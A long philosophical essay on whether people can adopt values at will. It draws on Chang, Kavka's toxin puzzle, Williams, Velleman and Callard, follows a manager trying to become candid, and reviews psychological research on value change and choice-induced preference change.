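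Chang argues that such principles don't make our reasons "up to us" in any special way. If you punch someone on the nose, you have a reason to make amends, just as you have a reason to swerve if a boulder falls in your path. You chose to throw the punch, but you didn't choose that punching someone gives you a reason to make amends. The same would be true of a commitment if a principle determined which reasons followed from it.

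Chang is right about the difference, but the critic can accept it. The manager could still decide whether to commit herself, and to which ideal, and her decision would still change what she has reason to do. Many people who say they chose their values may mean only this. To show that the will itself is the source of some reasons, Chang needs to establish that people have more freedom than the critic allows, which is much less obvious from ordinary experience.

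### Whether a commitment can bind

Chang thinks that people can end their commitments at will as well as make them. Schaab objects that a reason has no real authority over a person unless she can fail to respond to it. Suppose the manager sees her colleague's anxious face and praises the poor draft after all. If this shows that she has stopped willing candour to count, she no longer has the will-based reason, so she hasn't gone against it. It seems, then, that she can't fail to respond to such a reason.

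Chang partly answers this by saying that a commitment can persist over time as well as begin at a particular moment. The manager may still be committed to candour when her nerve fails, just as someone who has promised herself to give up smoking can break that promise without changing her mind about quitting. If so, the manager has gone against a reason she still has, and she will probably be annoyed with herself.

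But she could also have dropped the commitment when she saw her colleague's face, and nothing in the commitment gave her a reason to keep it. By then she may have other reasons to be candid. If her staff have started to rely on her honest opinion, she would let them down by going back to flattery. Chang calls such things the "downstream effects" of a commitment, but they create given reasons, which don't depend on her will. On the first morning, when nobody knows about her decision, the commitment can guide her only as long as she keeps it.

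Schaab suggests that to commit oneself is to hold oneself accountable. If Arnold is standing on Bella's foot, Bella can demand that he move, and her authority to demand it gives him a reason to do so. Schaab thinks a person who makes a commitment makes a similar demand on herself and so has an obligation to herself. This explains why people reproach themselves when they lapse, but it is less clear that the obligation stops them from releasing themselves from it. Bella can release Arnold by telling him that she doesn't mind, and the manager, who both makes the demand and has to meet it, could presumably do the same.

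Chang could say that ending a commitment takes more than a passing thought. She describes willing as putting one's whole agency behind something, and notes that a person can decide to exercise every day but fail to will it. If commitments are like that, the manager can't drop candour merely by telling herself that she has. But the harder it is for her to drop candour at will, the less likely it seems that she could have adopted it at will in a single evening.

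### Kay's alternative

In *The Normative Insignificance of the Will* (2025), Jason Kay doubts that commitments create reasons at all. According to the summary on PhilArchive, he accepts that being a committed gardener makes some practical difference, but rejects what he calls the standard view, that the commitment gives the gardener a further reason to garden. He also rejects the idea that the will can change what people have reason to do.

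An earlier paper, Kay's *When Reasons Run Out*, suggests what could take its place. In Kay's example, Ann is choosing between vanilla and chocolate ice cream. Neither flavour is objectively better, but she likes vanilla and detests chocolate, so it seems sensible for her to choose vanilla. Some philosophers conclude that her liking gives her a reason. Others appeal to the greater pleasure she will get from vanilla, but Kay points out that people also follow their inclinations when pleasure isn't at issue, as when an employer chooses between two equally deserving candidates and one appeals to him more. Kay proposes that when a person can't decide by judging what she has most reason to do, she may rationally choose something just because she favours it, though her favouring it doesn't become a reason.

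Kay sets Chang's hybrid view aside in that paper, but his proposal can be extended to commitment. When the manager's reasons for candour and tact did not settle the choice, she was free to follow whichever ideal attracted her more, which was candour. She did not need the power to create reasons, because she was permitted to act without a decisive one.

The two accounts differ about the next morning. Chang can say that if the manager is still committed to candour and praises the poor draft, she fails to do what she has most reason to do. If she only had permission to follow what she favoured, she could praise the draft without making a mistake as soon as tact appealed to her more. Most people would think she had let herself down, which seems to support Chang. But someone who sides with Kay could say her fault is inconsistency, because she has told herself to be candid, hasn't changed her mind,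 and is flattering people anyway. People can be inconsistent in this way about plans they had no good reason to make, so her lapse doesn't show that her commitment gave her a reason.

This explanation is simpler than Chang's, because most philosophers already accept that it can be irrational for people not to follow their own plans. It also leaves the manager less to choose. Ann didn't decide to like vanilla, and the manager may not have decided to find candour more attractive than tact.

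## What a person can and cannot do at will in adopting an ideal

Whatever drew the manager to candour, she did decide something on the evening after her project failed. People have direct voluntary control over only some parts of valuing. They can bring those parts about simply by deciding to, as they can raise an arm. If they had such control over every part, a person could come to value candour, or anything else, in one evening.

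### What obeys a decision

Action is the easiest part to control. The manager criticised her colleague's poor draft although she felt rude doing it. She also has some control over her attention. She can't help noticing that he looks anxious, but she can turn back to the page and ask herself whether the second paragraph follows from the first.

She can also decide what to count as a reason. Michael Bratman, who raised the bootstrapping objection, argues that people govern themselves partly through policies about their own deliberation. Unlike an ordinary policy about what to do, such as never taking work home, a self-governing policy concerns how much weight to give a consideration when deciding what to do. The manager might adopt a policy of giving no weight to how much someone would enjoy praise when she comments on his work. She will still want to please him, but she won't treat that as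 a reason to praise the work. Bratman thinks such a policy can represent where she stands in a way that a passing desire can't, because it keeps her plans and conduct coherent over time.

Callard (2018) writes in *The Problem of Self-Creation* that Bratman introduced these policies for cases where a person's value judgments leave several pursuits looking equally good. A policy could therefore settle what Sartre's student does next, though Callard, much like Taylor, argues that it wouldn't create his concern for his mother or his country. She also discusses Richard Holton's account of resolutions. Someone who resolves to stop smoking expects temptation to distort his judgment, so it can be rational for him not to reopen the question when he wants a cigarette. The manager can likewise stick to her resolution without reconsidering it when she sees her colleague's face.

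Scheffler's list includes a disposition to treat certain facts as reasons, which a person can lack even after adopting a policy. Someone who values candour notices without effort that a compliment would be hollow, while the manager still has to remember to ask herself whether it would be. In the first weeks, she may follow her policy in meetings she has prepared for but forget it in unplanned conversations.

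### Deciding to believe

Scheffler's list begins with the belief that the thing is worthwhile. Suppose another manager thinks candour is overrated but notices that her firm promotes frank people. She would benefit from believing that candour is worthwhile, but she probably could not decide to believe it.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that nobody can believe something just by deciding to. In "Deciding to Believe", an essay reprinted by Williams, in *Problems of the Self*, he contrasts belief with blushing. A man can make himself blush by walking into an embarrassing situation or by picturing one. We can also imagine someone who simply blushes, as other people hold their breath. If nobody can do that, it is just a fact about human beings. Williams reads Hume as treating belief in the same way, and he thinks Hume was wrong. His own argument goes roughly as follows:

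1. If a person could acquire a belief at will, she could acquire it whether or not it was true, and she would know this.
2. To believe something is to take it to be true.
3. So if she were fully aware of what she was doing, she could hardly think of the state she was about to produce as a belief.
4. Afterwards, she couldn't regard it as a belief of hers and also know that she had acquired it at will.
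5. She would therefore have to think, about each of her successes, that it had never happened.
6. But someone who can believe things at will must be able to know that she can, so nobody has this ability.

A Harvard seminar handout, *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), sets out several ways to resist Williams's argument. The argument's last step assumes that people can know about all their abilities by noticing themselves using them. But people know they can forget things, even though they can't identify a particular thing as forgotten while they are still forgetting it. A defender of Williams can reply that forgetting isn't something people do, and that people normally know what they can do from doing it. The first step is also open to question. Someone might claim only that people can choose what to believe when the evidence doesn't settle the matter, and Williams's argument is less effective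 against this more modest view.

The modest claim could matter for ideals, since the evidence about how to live is often inconclusive. But it wouldn't help the manager who thinks candour is overrated, because she has already reached a view. Someone who can't tell whether candour is worthwhile could instead live by it for a while to find out.

Williams's argument also doesn't apply where a decision makes the belief true. Parents who name their son Winston can believe straight away that he is called Winston. If Chang is right that commitment creates reasons, a person who commits herself to candour can believe straight away that she has a new reason to be candid, without ignoring the truth. Williams's argument therefore makes it hard to see how a person could decide to believe that candour was already worthwhile before she decided, but it doesn't refute voluntarism about values.

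A desire for a saucer of mud doesn't represent the mud as being any particular way, at least not as plainly as a belief does, so the inability to want it at will may be more like the inability to blush at will. Perhaps some people could learn to summon emotions such as pride or tenderness, as actors summon tears. But Scheffler's list also requires that the person experience her emotions as merited. If the manager took a drug that made her feel proud after every blunt remark, and knew that the drug was responsible, she would find it hard to feel that her pride was merited. Experiencing an emotion as merited is enough like believing something for Williams's argument to apply to it too.

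### Intending to live by an ideal

Intentions seem easier to control than beliefs, since people form them all day long. Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) describes a case in which someone has a large incentive to form a simple intention and can't do it. An eccentric billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check whether you have the intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, and you are free to change your mind once you have been paid.

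You first think of intending to drink the toxin and changing your mind later, but if that is your plan at midnight, you don't intend to drink it. You then consider really drinking it, since a million dollars is worth a day's illness. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking can't affect that. You already know that you will then have a good reason not to drink and no reason to drink. You could give yourself a reason by hiring someone to kill you if you don't drink, but the contract rules this out, along with hypnosis and arranging to forget the facts. As midnight approaches, you grit your teeth and mutter that you will drink the toxin.

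Kavka concludes that an intention is a disposition to act that depends on the person's reasons for the action, not a command that people can give themselves whenever they like. You have every reason to *intend* to drink the toxin, but none to drink it. He argues that people's reasons for acting limit what they can intend, just as evidence limits what they can believe. *Reasons to Intend* puts the comparison in terms of standard and non-standard reasons. Evidence that something is true is a standard reason to believe it, and a reason to do something is a standard reason to intend to do it. A prize for having the belief or the intention is a non-standard reason.

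Adopting an ideal involves intending to be guided by it, so the same limit applies. Suppose the manager's firm paid a bonus on Friday to everyone who had sincerely adopted candour by then, and never checked what they did afterwards. Someone who saw no point in being candid could recite the pledge, but she couldn't adopt the ideal for the sake of the bonus. The manager who gave up flattery could adopt it because she thought her staff would be better off hearing the truth from her.

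People can often adopt an ideal even when they expect to fail. In the toxin puzzle, you are offered a prize for intending to drink a toxin, whether or not you later drink it. Philosophers disagree about why you can't form that intention. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* distinguishes those who appeal to your lack of reasons for drinking from those who appeal to your belief that you won't drink it, or won't even try. A manager who is nearly certain that she will flatter someone this week can still adopt candour as an ideal, because people can fall short of an ideal. She only needs to expect that she will try.

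Kavka mentions that people who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves might win the million, because they could promise themselves to drink the toxin. He calls them strange, but they already have an ideal of steadfastness, which gives them a reason to drink. So the ideals a person already holds partly determine which others she can adopt just by deciding to.

### Habit, company and exposure

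Nearly everyone agrees that people can change their beliefs and feelings indirectly. In the classic example, Pascal advised people who wanted to believe in God to spend time with believers and go to mass. Williams considers more drastic methods, such as hypnosis. A father has strong evidence that his son has drowned, but he wants to believe that the boy is alive. Hypnosis can't help him if he really wants his son to be alive, but it might if he only wants relief from his misery. Williams thinks using it for relief would be deeply irrational, partly because the father would have to get rid of one piece of evidence after another, perhaps without end.

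Some indirect ways of acquiring a value resemble the hypnotist, and others resemble gathering evidence. The philosopher Paul Katsafanas gives an example of the second, better kind in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* (2019). He used to detest running. He liked being outdoors and having time to clear his mind, but he wanted to stop at every moment of a run. He deliberately kept at it, hoping to enjoy it. Running became easier, he noticed that he liked holding to a course despite the pain, and eventually he loved running itself. His habit removed an obstacle and showed him things about running that he couldn't have noticed without doing it.

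Spending time with people who hold an ideal can give a person evidence of its worth, but it can also influence her in ways that have little to do with that worth. Suppose a manager who flatters people has lunch with a frank colleague every week. She may see that people trust his praise and bring him their problems early, which is evidence in favour of candour. She may also start to imitate him because she wants him to like her, which is much the same motive that made her a flatterer. Repeated exposure to an ideal can also either show her its merits or simply make her fond of it, since people grow fond of many things merely because they are familiar.

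Williams argues that a person couldn't keep a belief she had acquired at will if she knew how she had acquired it. This suggests a test for ideals. A manager who values candour can ask whether she would still think it worthwhile if she kept in mind how she came to think so. Her view passes easily if she came to it by seeing honest comments improve people's work. If she came to it by spending a year with people who sneer at tact, it fails the test, although it might still be true.

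Only experiments can show how well any of these methods works. But even when they work, a person doesn't control the outcome the way she controls her arm. For example, she can decide to run every morning for a year and still hate running at the end of it.

### Acting the part

Katsafanas liked some things about running from the start, but Velleman explains how an ideal can move someone who doesn't yet have the desires that go with it. He defines an ideal as an image of another person, or a currently untrue image of oneself, "that one can get ..."

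Velleman's explanation depends on two sources of motivation. People want to make sense of what they are doing, so they tend to do what fits the story they are telling about themselves. They also have general stores of energy, such as aggression or tenderness, which imagination can direct at many different things but can't supply. Velleman noticed both when he and his wife studied Tae Kwon Do. He had no wish to hurt her, but he kicked at her head with a zeal that his interest in fitness couldn't explain. He was imagining that he had to fend off an attacker, and this gave his aggression a target. Students without much aggression could imagine the same attack, but their yells came out as peeps.

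Velleman applies this to a colleague who gave up smoking. The colleague could never find a good reason to refuse the next cigarette, since he could always stop after that one. He succeeded by thinking of himself as a non-smoker, which was false at first but became true as he kept up the pretence. A smoker who is trying to stop expects cravings and can easily imagine relapsing, whereas a non-smoker would find the same sensation an odd irritation and would see no sense in lighting a cigarette.

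Velleman thinks people can learn generosity in a similar way. Someone who gives money away only because he wants to resemble a generous person isn't yet acting out of generosity. He will do better to imagine that he *is* generous and draw on whatever tenderness he has. The manager could likewise imagine that she has always spoken frankly, and treat the urge to say something sweet as a passing twinge. If she draws on her irritation with bad work, she may become good at being harsh. Her comments are more likely to help her colleague if she draws on her fondness for him.

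Velleman admits that this is risky. While pretending, the colleague ignored facts that gave him real reasons, such as how much he would enjoy a cigarette. People who get carried away with an ideal can also ignore facts that they shouldn't. Sparring students put their respect for each other out of mind but rely on it to hold back their kicks. Likewise, the manager needs her kindness to stop her on the day her colleague's mother dies, even if she is thinking only about being frank.

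*Motivation by Ideal. A reaction to J.David Velleman* (2004) recommends that people identify with the quest for an ideal instead of with the ideal itself, and consider the harm their pursuit might do. This advice suits candour particularly well, because a woman who pretends to herself that she has always been frank isn't being frank with herself. She could tell her staff that she has been flattering them and is trying to stop. Velleman could answer that she would then be casting herself as a flatterer fighting temptation, and that people who see themselves this way tend to give in. She may do best to admit the truth when she thinks about her progress and forget about it when she has a draft in front of her.

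### Values a person doesn't yet grasp

The manager has a fair idea of what candour is. Other people set out to acquire values that they barely understand, as when someone who finds symphonies dull signs up for a class in the hope of learning to love them. Callard argues that such cases seem impossible on the usual accounts of how people change themselves. She adapts a dilemma from Galen Strawson, who was attacking the idea of moral responsibility:

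1. A person's new value either follows rationally from values she already has, or it doesn't.
2. If it follows, she has only worked out what she was already committed to, and the value isn't really new.
3. If it doesn't follow, she acquired it by accident, on a whim or through outside influence, so it isn't her own doing.
4. Either way, she hasn't given herself a new value.

A possible objection to the second step is that working out one's commitments can take years and change a person a great deal. Callard accepts that it can, but says the same problem then arises about how the person acquired the earlier values.

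Callard doesn't deny that much self-improvement fits the second step. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (2017), she recalls visiting relatives in Hungary as a vegetarian and repeatedly refusing the meat they had cooked. She decided that a good guest should eat it, and even enjoy it, so she tried to change her tastes. She calls this self-cultivation, because she already valued hospitality and knew what the change was for. Her decision to study Classics was different because, as a college senior, she could say only that she wanted a fulfilling life, not what the fulfilment would be like. She translated thousands of pages, memorised dates and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin. In the better moments, she began to see the value she had been looking for.

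Callard calls this second kind of change aspiration, the gradual work of coming to hold a value one does not yet fully grasp. She thinks the dilemma rests on a misunderstanding of how the earlier and later selves are related. The two selves must be rationally connected for the change to be a person's own work, but the value isn't new if it derives from the earlier self's values. These requirements conflict only if the earlier self has to justify the later one. Callard reverses this relation, so that the aspirant tries to live up to the person she hopes to become, and that person's fuller understanding is the standard for judging her efforts. The student's present desires, not her future self, cause her to go to the concert, but whether she is making progress depends on an understanding she doesn't have yet.

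The aspirant acts on what Callard calls a proleptic reason. *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) explains that she knows she doesn't properly appreciate the value she is trying to acquire, and feels a need to improve. Part of her reason appeals to her as she is now, and she will fully understand the other part only later. A music student may promise herself chocolate for listening to the end of a symphony, or pinch herself to stay awake. Someone who loved music wouldn't need to pinch herself. But the student isn't listening only for chocolate or a good grade, since she would refuse a method that got her the grade without teaching her to appreciate the music.

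A student who is learning to appreciate music can't yet judge her own progress, so she relies on teachers and friends who already love it. Callard compares them to someone steadying a child on a bicycle, who gives less and less support as the child learns to balance. But the student can't have her teacher appreciate music for her the way a patient can leave medical knowledge to her doctor.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul raises a related problem about decisions. Some experiences teach people what they couldn't have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. Her examples include having a child and the imaginary case of becoming a vampire. A childless woman can't judge what parenthood would be like for her by imagining it, and once she is a parent she may judge it by preferences she doesn't have now. Paul suggests that she can still choose rationally by asking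 whether she wants to find out who she would become.

*Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book in The Philosophers' Magazine, says that philosophers writing about such decisions tend to suppose that deliberation ends in a simple decision to be changed, and that the change then unfolds by itself. This may be nearly true of becoming a vampire, but a person learning to love music has to keep working at it and could stop at any time. Paul's problem is also less serious for many ideals than for parenthood. The manager has probably been frank with a sister or an old friend, so she knows something of what candour is like, and she can try it for a week without committing her future.

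### Whether aspiration needs a special kind of reason

Katsafanas accepts that people work to acquire new values, but he doubts that this is puzzling. When he began to run, he had enough ordinary reasons, such as the fresh air and the challenge. As he became fitter and noticed more, he gained other reasons. It was rational for him to run at each point, and no single reason had to explain the whole process. He also sees no need for a special theory of reasons that have two sides. Nobody finds it mysterious that a good athlete wants to win but also wants opponents who might beat him, even though neither wish alone describes his aim.

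Katsafanas adds that people rarely understand their goals completely. A man arguing with a friend may know that he is arguing about who was at fault but not notice his jealousy. The music student can say that music seems valuable to her, that people she respects love it, and that she would like to know why. He thinks this is an ordinary reason to take the class.

He seems right that ordinary reasons can explain why the student goes to the concert, and these reasons also answer the dilemma fairly well. Her wish to understand what her friends hear doesn't entail that she will love music, so the love is new when it comes, but she didn't acquire it on a whim. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* raises a related doubt about whether Callard's examples are true to life, since her aspirants seem to respect their pursuits without any real desire to engage in them. Most people who take up music already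 enjoy some of it.

Callard's account is more useful in explaining how an aspirant can go wrong. The student may think that appreciating a symphony means recognising its themes. If she gets very good at that, she has succeeded by her present standard. To say that she has further to go, we need a better understanding of music than hers. But her later self is a doubtful source for that better understanding. Suppose the manager aims at candour and gradually becomes a bully who looks back on her gentler self with contempt. Her later self approves of the change, just as a music lover's would. Callard leaves such cases aside because she deals only with changes for the better, but to exclude them she needs some account of which changes are for the better. A realist will say that the standard for this has to come from the value, not from the person's later self.

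Callard considers the proposal that the value of music itself guides the student. She replies that pinching oneself makes sense as a response to music only in light of the proper appreciation that the pinching is meant to lead to. That seems true, but it shows only that we need to mention proper appreciation to understand the pinching, not that the student's future self makes that appreciation proper.

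### A year of candour

The failed project had convinced the manager that candour was worthwhile. She didn't form that belief at will, and she could hardly have adopted the ideal without it. On the first evening, she did decide to tell people what she thought of their work, to give no weight to whether they would like it, and to ask a frank colleague to look over her written comments. All of this was in place by the next morning.

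For the first two months, she treats candour as pointing out faults. She tells a trainee in front of six people that his figures are wrong. The frank colleague then asks whether she had read the appendix, where the trainee explained the figures. She hadn't. She begins to see that saying what she thinks isn't worth much unless she has thought it through first. Until then, her effort was mostly self-cultivation, since she wanted her staff's trust and candour was a way to get it. Now she is also learning what candour is, which she couldn't have specified when she first decided to adopt it.

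In the fourth month, she praises a report and sees that its author believes her. This surprises her, because her praise had meant nothing for years. It gives her a new reason to be candid, just as running gave Katsafanas new reasons to run. But she still thinks about herself too much. When she slips and flatters someone, she first thinks that she has spoiled her record, and only later wonders whether he will now send out a bad proposal. Callard notices the same thing in people who are trying to become kind, whose worries about their own progress make it harder for them to see the hurt they have caused. Callard thinks we should expect this of someone who is still acquiring a value.

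In her eighth month of trying to be more candid, a woman calls her director's weak plan impressive and feels ashamed that night. In the first week, she had felt embarrassed after being blunt. She didn't choose this change in her feelings, and she couldn't have brought it about by deciding to.

By the end of the year, candour may have become one of her values. The best evidence would be feelings and perceptions she hadn't deliberately brought about, such as annoyance when a salesman flatters her, or disappointment at missing a meeting where someone needed an honest opinion. She would notice an insincere compliment without consulting her policy. She would also recognise when candour is inappropriate, and wouldn't feel that she had broken a rule by keeping quiet about a grieving colleague's draft.

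Candour may instead have remained a rule for her. She gives honest comments whenever her policy requires them, and she is relieved when nobody asks. If a client misunderstands something to the firm's advantage, she may not correct him, because her policy covers only what she says about people's work. She isn't a fraud, and her staff may benefit nearly as much. She still believes that candour is worthwhile and holds herself to it, so it is one of her ideals, but she hasn't come to value it in Scheffler's full sense.

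Or she may be pretending. She has a reputation for plain speaking and enjoys it. She is blunt with trainees, who can't hurt her, and charming to the director. If candour would harm her interests and nobody would know she had held back, she drops it without regret. She was acting a part in the first month too, but at that time she hoped to become candid and corrected herself when her frank colleague caught her out, whereas now she minds a lapse only when someone notices it.

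We can't tell from one incident which of these has happened. A woman who values candour may still flatter a director who could dismiss her. Barak's illness showed how hard it can be to tell whether someone has stopped valuing a thing or is temporarily unable to respond to it. She may also have come to value candour with her staff while merely following a rule with her superiors. Her sincere report is some evidence, but she has an interest in the answer and a long habit of telling people what pleases them.

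A person can choose when to adopt candour as an ideal, but not when she will come to value it, or whether she ever will. After a year of sincerely trying to be candid, she might conclude that tact matters more than she had thought. Some people can't even adopt the ideal. Someone who sees nothing good in candour has no reason to form the intention, and someone under a volitional necessity may find that she can't bring herself to say a wounding thing and doesn't want to be able to.

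This affects what other people can fairly expect of her. Her staff could ask for honest comments from the first morning and blame her if she went back to telling them that everything was wonderful. It would make little sense to blame her for still feeling rude in the third month. They would have better grounds for complaint if she had avoided every occasion on which the feeling might have changed, for example by sending her comments through a deputy.

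## What psychology shows about changing one's values on purpose

Psychologists have measured how people's values change, both in surveys repeated over decades and in experiments that take half an hour. Their results are evidence about whether people can come to value something by deciding to, but no experiment directly addresses the normative question. An experiment can show that students rate helping others more highly after a set of exercises, but not that helping others has become more worthwhile or that the students now have reasons they lacked before.

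### Values over the years

Most of this research relies on a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who distinguishes ten kinds of value, such as benevolence, achievement, tradition and self-direction. In his original survey, people rate 57 items on a scale from -1 (opposed to their values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Researchers often combine the ten kinds into four groups: self-transcendence (concern for other people and the wider world), self-enhancement (success and power), openness to change, and conservation (security, conformity and tradition).

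A high rating doesn't show that a person values something in Scheffler's sense. It records what the person says is important, and Schwartz's theory treats values as socially desirable goals, so people may be reporting ideals they profess more than things they care about. For example, the manager who flattered her staff for years would probably have rated honesty highly throughout.

*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) analysed two long-running German surveys. One followed 1,209 highly educated peace activists and sympathisers, aged 28 on average at the start, from 1999 to 2017. The other covered 19,566 people from the general population, aged 21 on average at the start, from 1990 to 2016. In both surveys, the four groups of values changed until people were about 40. Self-transcendence and conservation became more important to them, and self-enhancement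 became less important. Openness to change declined overall in the general population but followed a curve among the activists.

The second survey used an older questionnaire, which measured conservation with items about a happy partnership and having children. Some of the rise in "conservation" may therefore mean only that people in their thirties cared about the families they now had.

Other researchers have found changes over shorter periods. Smallenbroek and colleagues describe an Australian study in which adults rated their values twice, two years apart. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.26 for power, which changed most, and 0.58 for self-direction, which changed least. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. These figures probably exaggerate the change, because people don't give exactly the same ratings twice even when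 their values stay the same. In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen and colleagues followed people in the Netherlands aged 16 to 84 for twelve years. Values changed in every generation, but most among Millennials, who came to rate benevolence and security higher and power lower. Their ratings of achievement and conformity didn't change. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* counts only the German and Dutch projects as having studied adult values over a substantial part of people's lives.

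Genes may also influence values. *The genetics of neuroticism and human values* (Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues, 2016) cites twin studies in which values and personality shared some of their genetic variation. It also reports that a genetic score for neuroticism, a tendency towards negative emotions, was related to the pattern of people's values. This doesn't show that anyone's values are fixed. As *Personality traits are less stable than people think* points out, genes also influence body weight, which people can change through diet and exercise.

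These findings fit Frankfurt's view fairly well. People's values seem to change gradually as they age and their circumstances change, and the surveys give no evidence that many people decided to care less about power. Schwartz suggests three sources of change in adults: events such as wars and economic crises, physical decline, and turning points such as marriage, parenthood and retirement. But people often choose to marry or have children, so they may change their values indirectly through those choices.

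Sartre could say that someone whose ratings stay the same for ten years has kept renewing the same project. The surveys can't rule this out, because someone who keeps choosing a value would give the same answers as someone who can't help having it. A realist could say that people in their thirties become better at seeing why other people matter. That may be true of some parents, but people may also lose interest in success because they have stopped expecting it.

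### Trying to change

The surveys show that values change, but not whether people can change them deliberately. In *The Dual Route to Value Change*, Bardi and Goodwin propose that values can change automatically or through effort. They list five things that help values change: priming (being exposed to ideas connected with a value), adapting to new circumstances, identifying with other people or groups, wanting to be consistent, and being persuaded directly.

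Arieli, Grant and Sagiv (2014), in *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others*, tried to make students value benevolence more. They ran three experiments with 142 undergraduates in total, aged 19 to 26. Some students did half an hour of exercises on the importance of helping others, which combined priming, self-persuasion and the wish to be consistent. The others did exercises on how flexible personality is. In the first experiment, American students rated benevolence higher after the exercises on helping. The second had the same result in Israel, where the students also became more willing to volunteer. In the third, the higher ratings lasted at least four weeks.

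The effects of a half-hour session lasted four weeks, which is a long time, but the experiments were small, averaging fewer than fifty students each. Students who have just spent half an hour on the importance of helping may also guess what the researchers hope to see. The greater willingness to volunteer is better evidence than the ratings, although being willing to volunteer takes less effort than volunteering.

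The experiments also don't show that people can choose their values, because the researchers chose benevolence and the students may never have set out to value it more. A defender of choice can say that a person could do the same exercises on her own for a value she had picked. Frankfurt could reply that nearly everyone already cares about some other people, and that the exercises made this concern more prominent. He would find it harder to explain a similar result for a value that meant nothing to the students beforehand. Smallenbroek and colleagues mention a study in which researchers measured the values of English police trainees before training and nine months after it. Those researchers concluded that people are more likely to develop a value further if it is already important to them.

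Psychologists have more evidence about people who set out to change their personality traits, which are lasting patterns in how a person feels and behaves. According to *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?*, about 60 per cent of young adults across many countries want to change their personality, and having this goal robustly predicts later change. But a goal can predict a change without causing it. For example, a shy student who wants to be more sociable may become so because of a choir they have just joined.

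*Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* describes a trial of digital coaching to help people change. Participants changed most in anxiety, sociability, productivity and organisation, which were largely the things people most want to change. In another study, people who could pick only three goals preferred becoming more sociable to becoming more assertive, and more productive to more responsible. The coaching paper suggests that people try harder to change whatever they think will improve their lives.

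Therapy can change traits even when that isn't its purpose. A review of 207 clinical studies, cited in *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention promote personality change?*, found that patients became less neurotic and more extraverted. Changes were already marked in treatments lasting more than four weeks. The evidence from people who aren't patients is preliminary. People who believe that change is possible also tend to be more successful at it, according to *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, though people who are already succeeding have more reason to believe it.

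A person can change a trait without coming to value anything new. Someone who learns to keep a tidy desk may still think tidiness is boring. If he learned it to get more work done, Callard would call this self-cultivation, because he already knew what the change was for. The studies of traits support the claim that people can deliberately change how they usually behave and feel. They don't show that someone can decide to value a thing for its own sake and then come to value it. The goals people pick suggest that most of them start from things they already want, such as friends or a better job.

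### Whether choosing something makes people like it more

People may also change their preferences without trying, by making choices. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced what is now called the free-choice experiment. Participants rate a set of objects, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. They usually rate the chosen object higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their attitudes and actions conflict. Someone who gives up an attractive poster can ease that discomfort by deciding the poster was never very good.

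More than fifty years later, Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that this result could appear even if nobody's preferences changed. People's ratings are imprecise. Suppose a woman slightly prefers a Monet print to a Chagall but happens to give both 7 out of 10. When she has to choose, she will probably take the Monet, and when she rates them again, she will probably rate it higher, because she liked it more all along.

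The same argument works for any two objects that start with equal ratings:

1. Each rating is the person's true liking for the object plus a random error, and the errors average out to zero.
2. The "spread" is the rise in the chosen object's rating minus the rise in the rejected object's rating. Since both started with the same rating, it equals the chosen object's second rating minus the rejected object's second rating.
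3. On average, this is the person's true liking for the chosen object minus her true liking for the rejected one.
4. People tend to choose what they truly like more, so the average spread is positive even if their likings never change.

Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, ran a computer simulation in which participants had fixed preferences but made random errors in their ratings and choices. The simulation still produced the pattern that dissonance theory predicts, so that pattern can appear without any change in preferences.

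Chen and Risen also tested the argument by asking 80 students at the University of Chicago to rank fifteen art prints twice. Half chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints before the second ranking, and the others chose after it. Among students who chose before it, the two prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places. Among those who hadn't yet chosen, the print they would later choose and the one they would later reject still moved apart by 1.75 places. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, 100 students knew they would receive the print they chose. The figures were 1.94 and 0.94 places, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

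Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later showed that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof is incorrect as stated, although they recovered the result in a more limited form. The error doesn't invalidate the experiments, in which the rankings moved apart before students chose.

Researchers have since looked for the effect in ways that avoid the problem. In one experiment that Izuma and Murayama describe, people chose between what they thought were the names of holiday destinations, flashed up for two thousandths of a second. The names were actually nonsense strings of letters, so the choices couldn't reveal any preference. People's ratings still rose for the destinations they thought they had chosen, but not for those that a computer chose for them. Pooling four experiments that dealt with the problem properly, Izuma and Murayama estimated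 the effect of choosing at 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of traditional experiments.

*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) later combined 43 studies with 2,191 participants, all using designs that avoid the problem. It estimated the effect at 0.40 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and found no sign that unpublished failures explained it. This is good evidence that choosing can change preferences a little. But the effect may not appear everywhere. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) reports a large preregistered online experiment about risky decisions that found no effect of merely choosing.

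There is less evidence about how long the effect lasts. In *When Flexibility Is Stable*, people chose between odours before smelling them, so their choices couldn't reflect what they already liked. Their choices still affected how pleasant they found the odours, and the change was stable over time. Other researchers retested their participants after three years, but Izuma and Murayama doubt that the comparison was fair, because participants made the control choices three years after the others.

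It is also unclear whether the choice itself causes the change. Lee and Pezzulo (2026) suggest in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework* that preferences may change while people are still deciding. In their example, someone rates a chocolate bar and an orange highly, mainly for their taste. When she has to choose between them, taste doesn't settle it, so she thinks more about health and takes the orange. Afterwards, she rates the orange higher because she is still thinking about health. They tested models of this process by simulation, using data from 457 people who had rated and chosen snacks.

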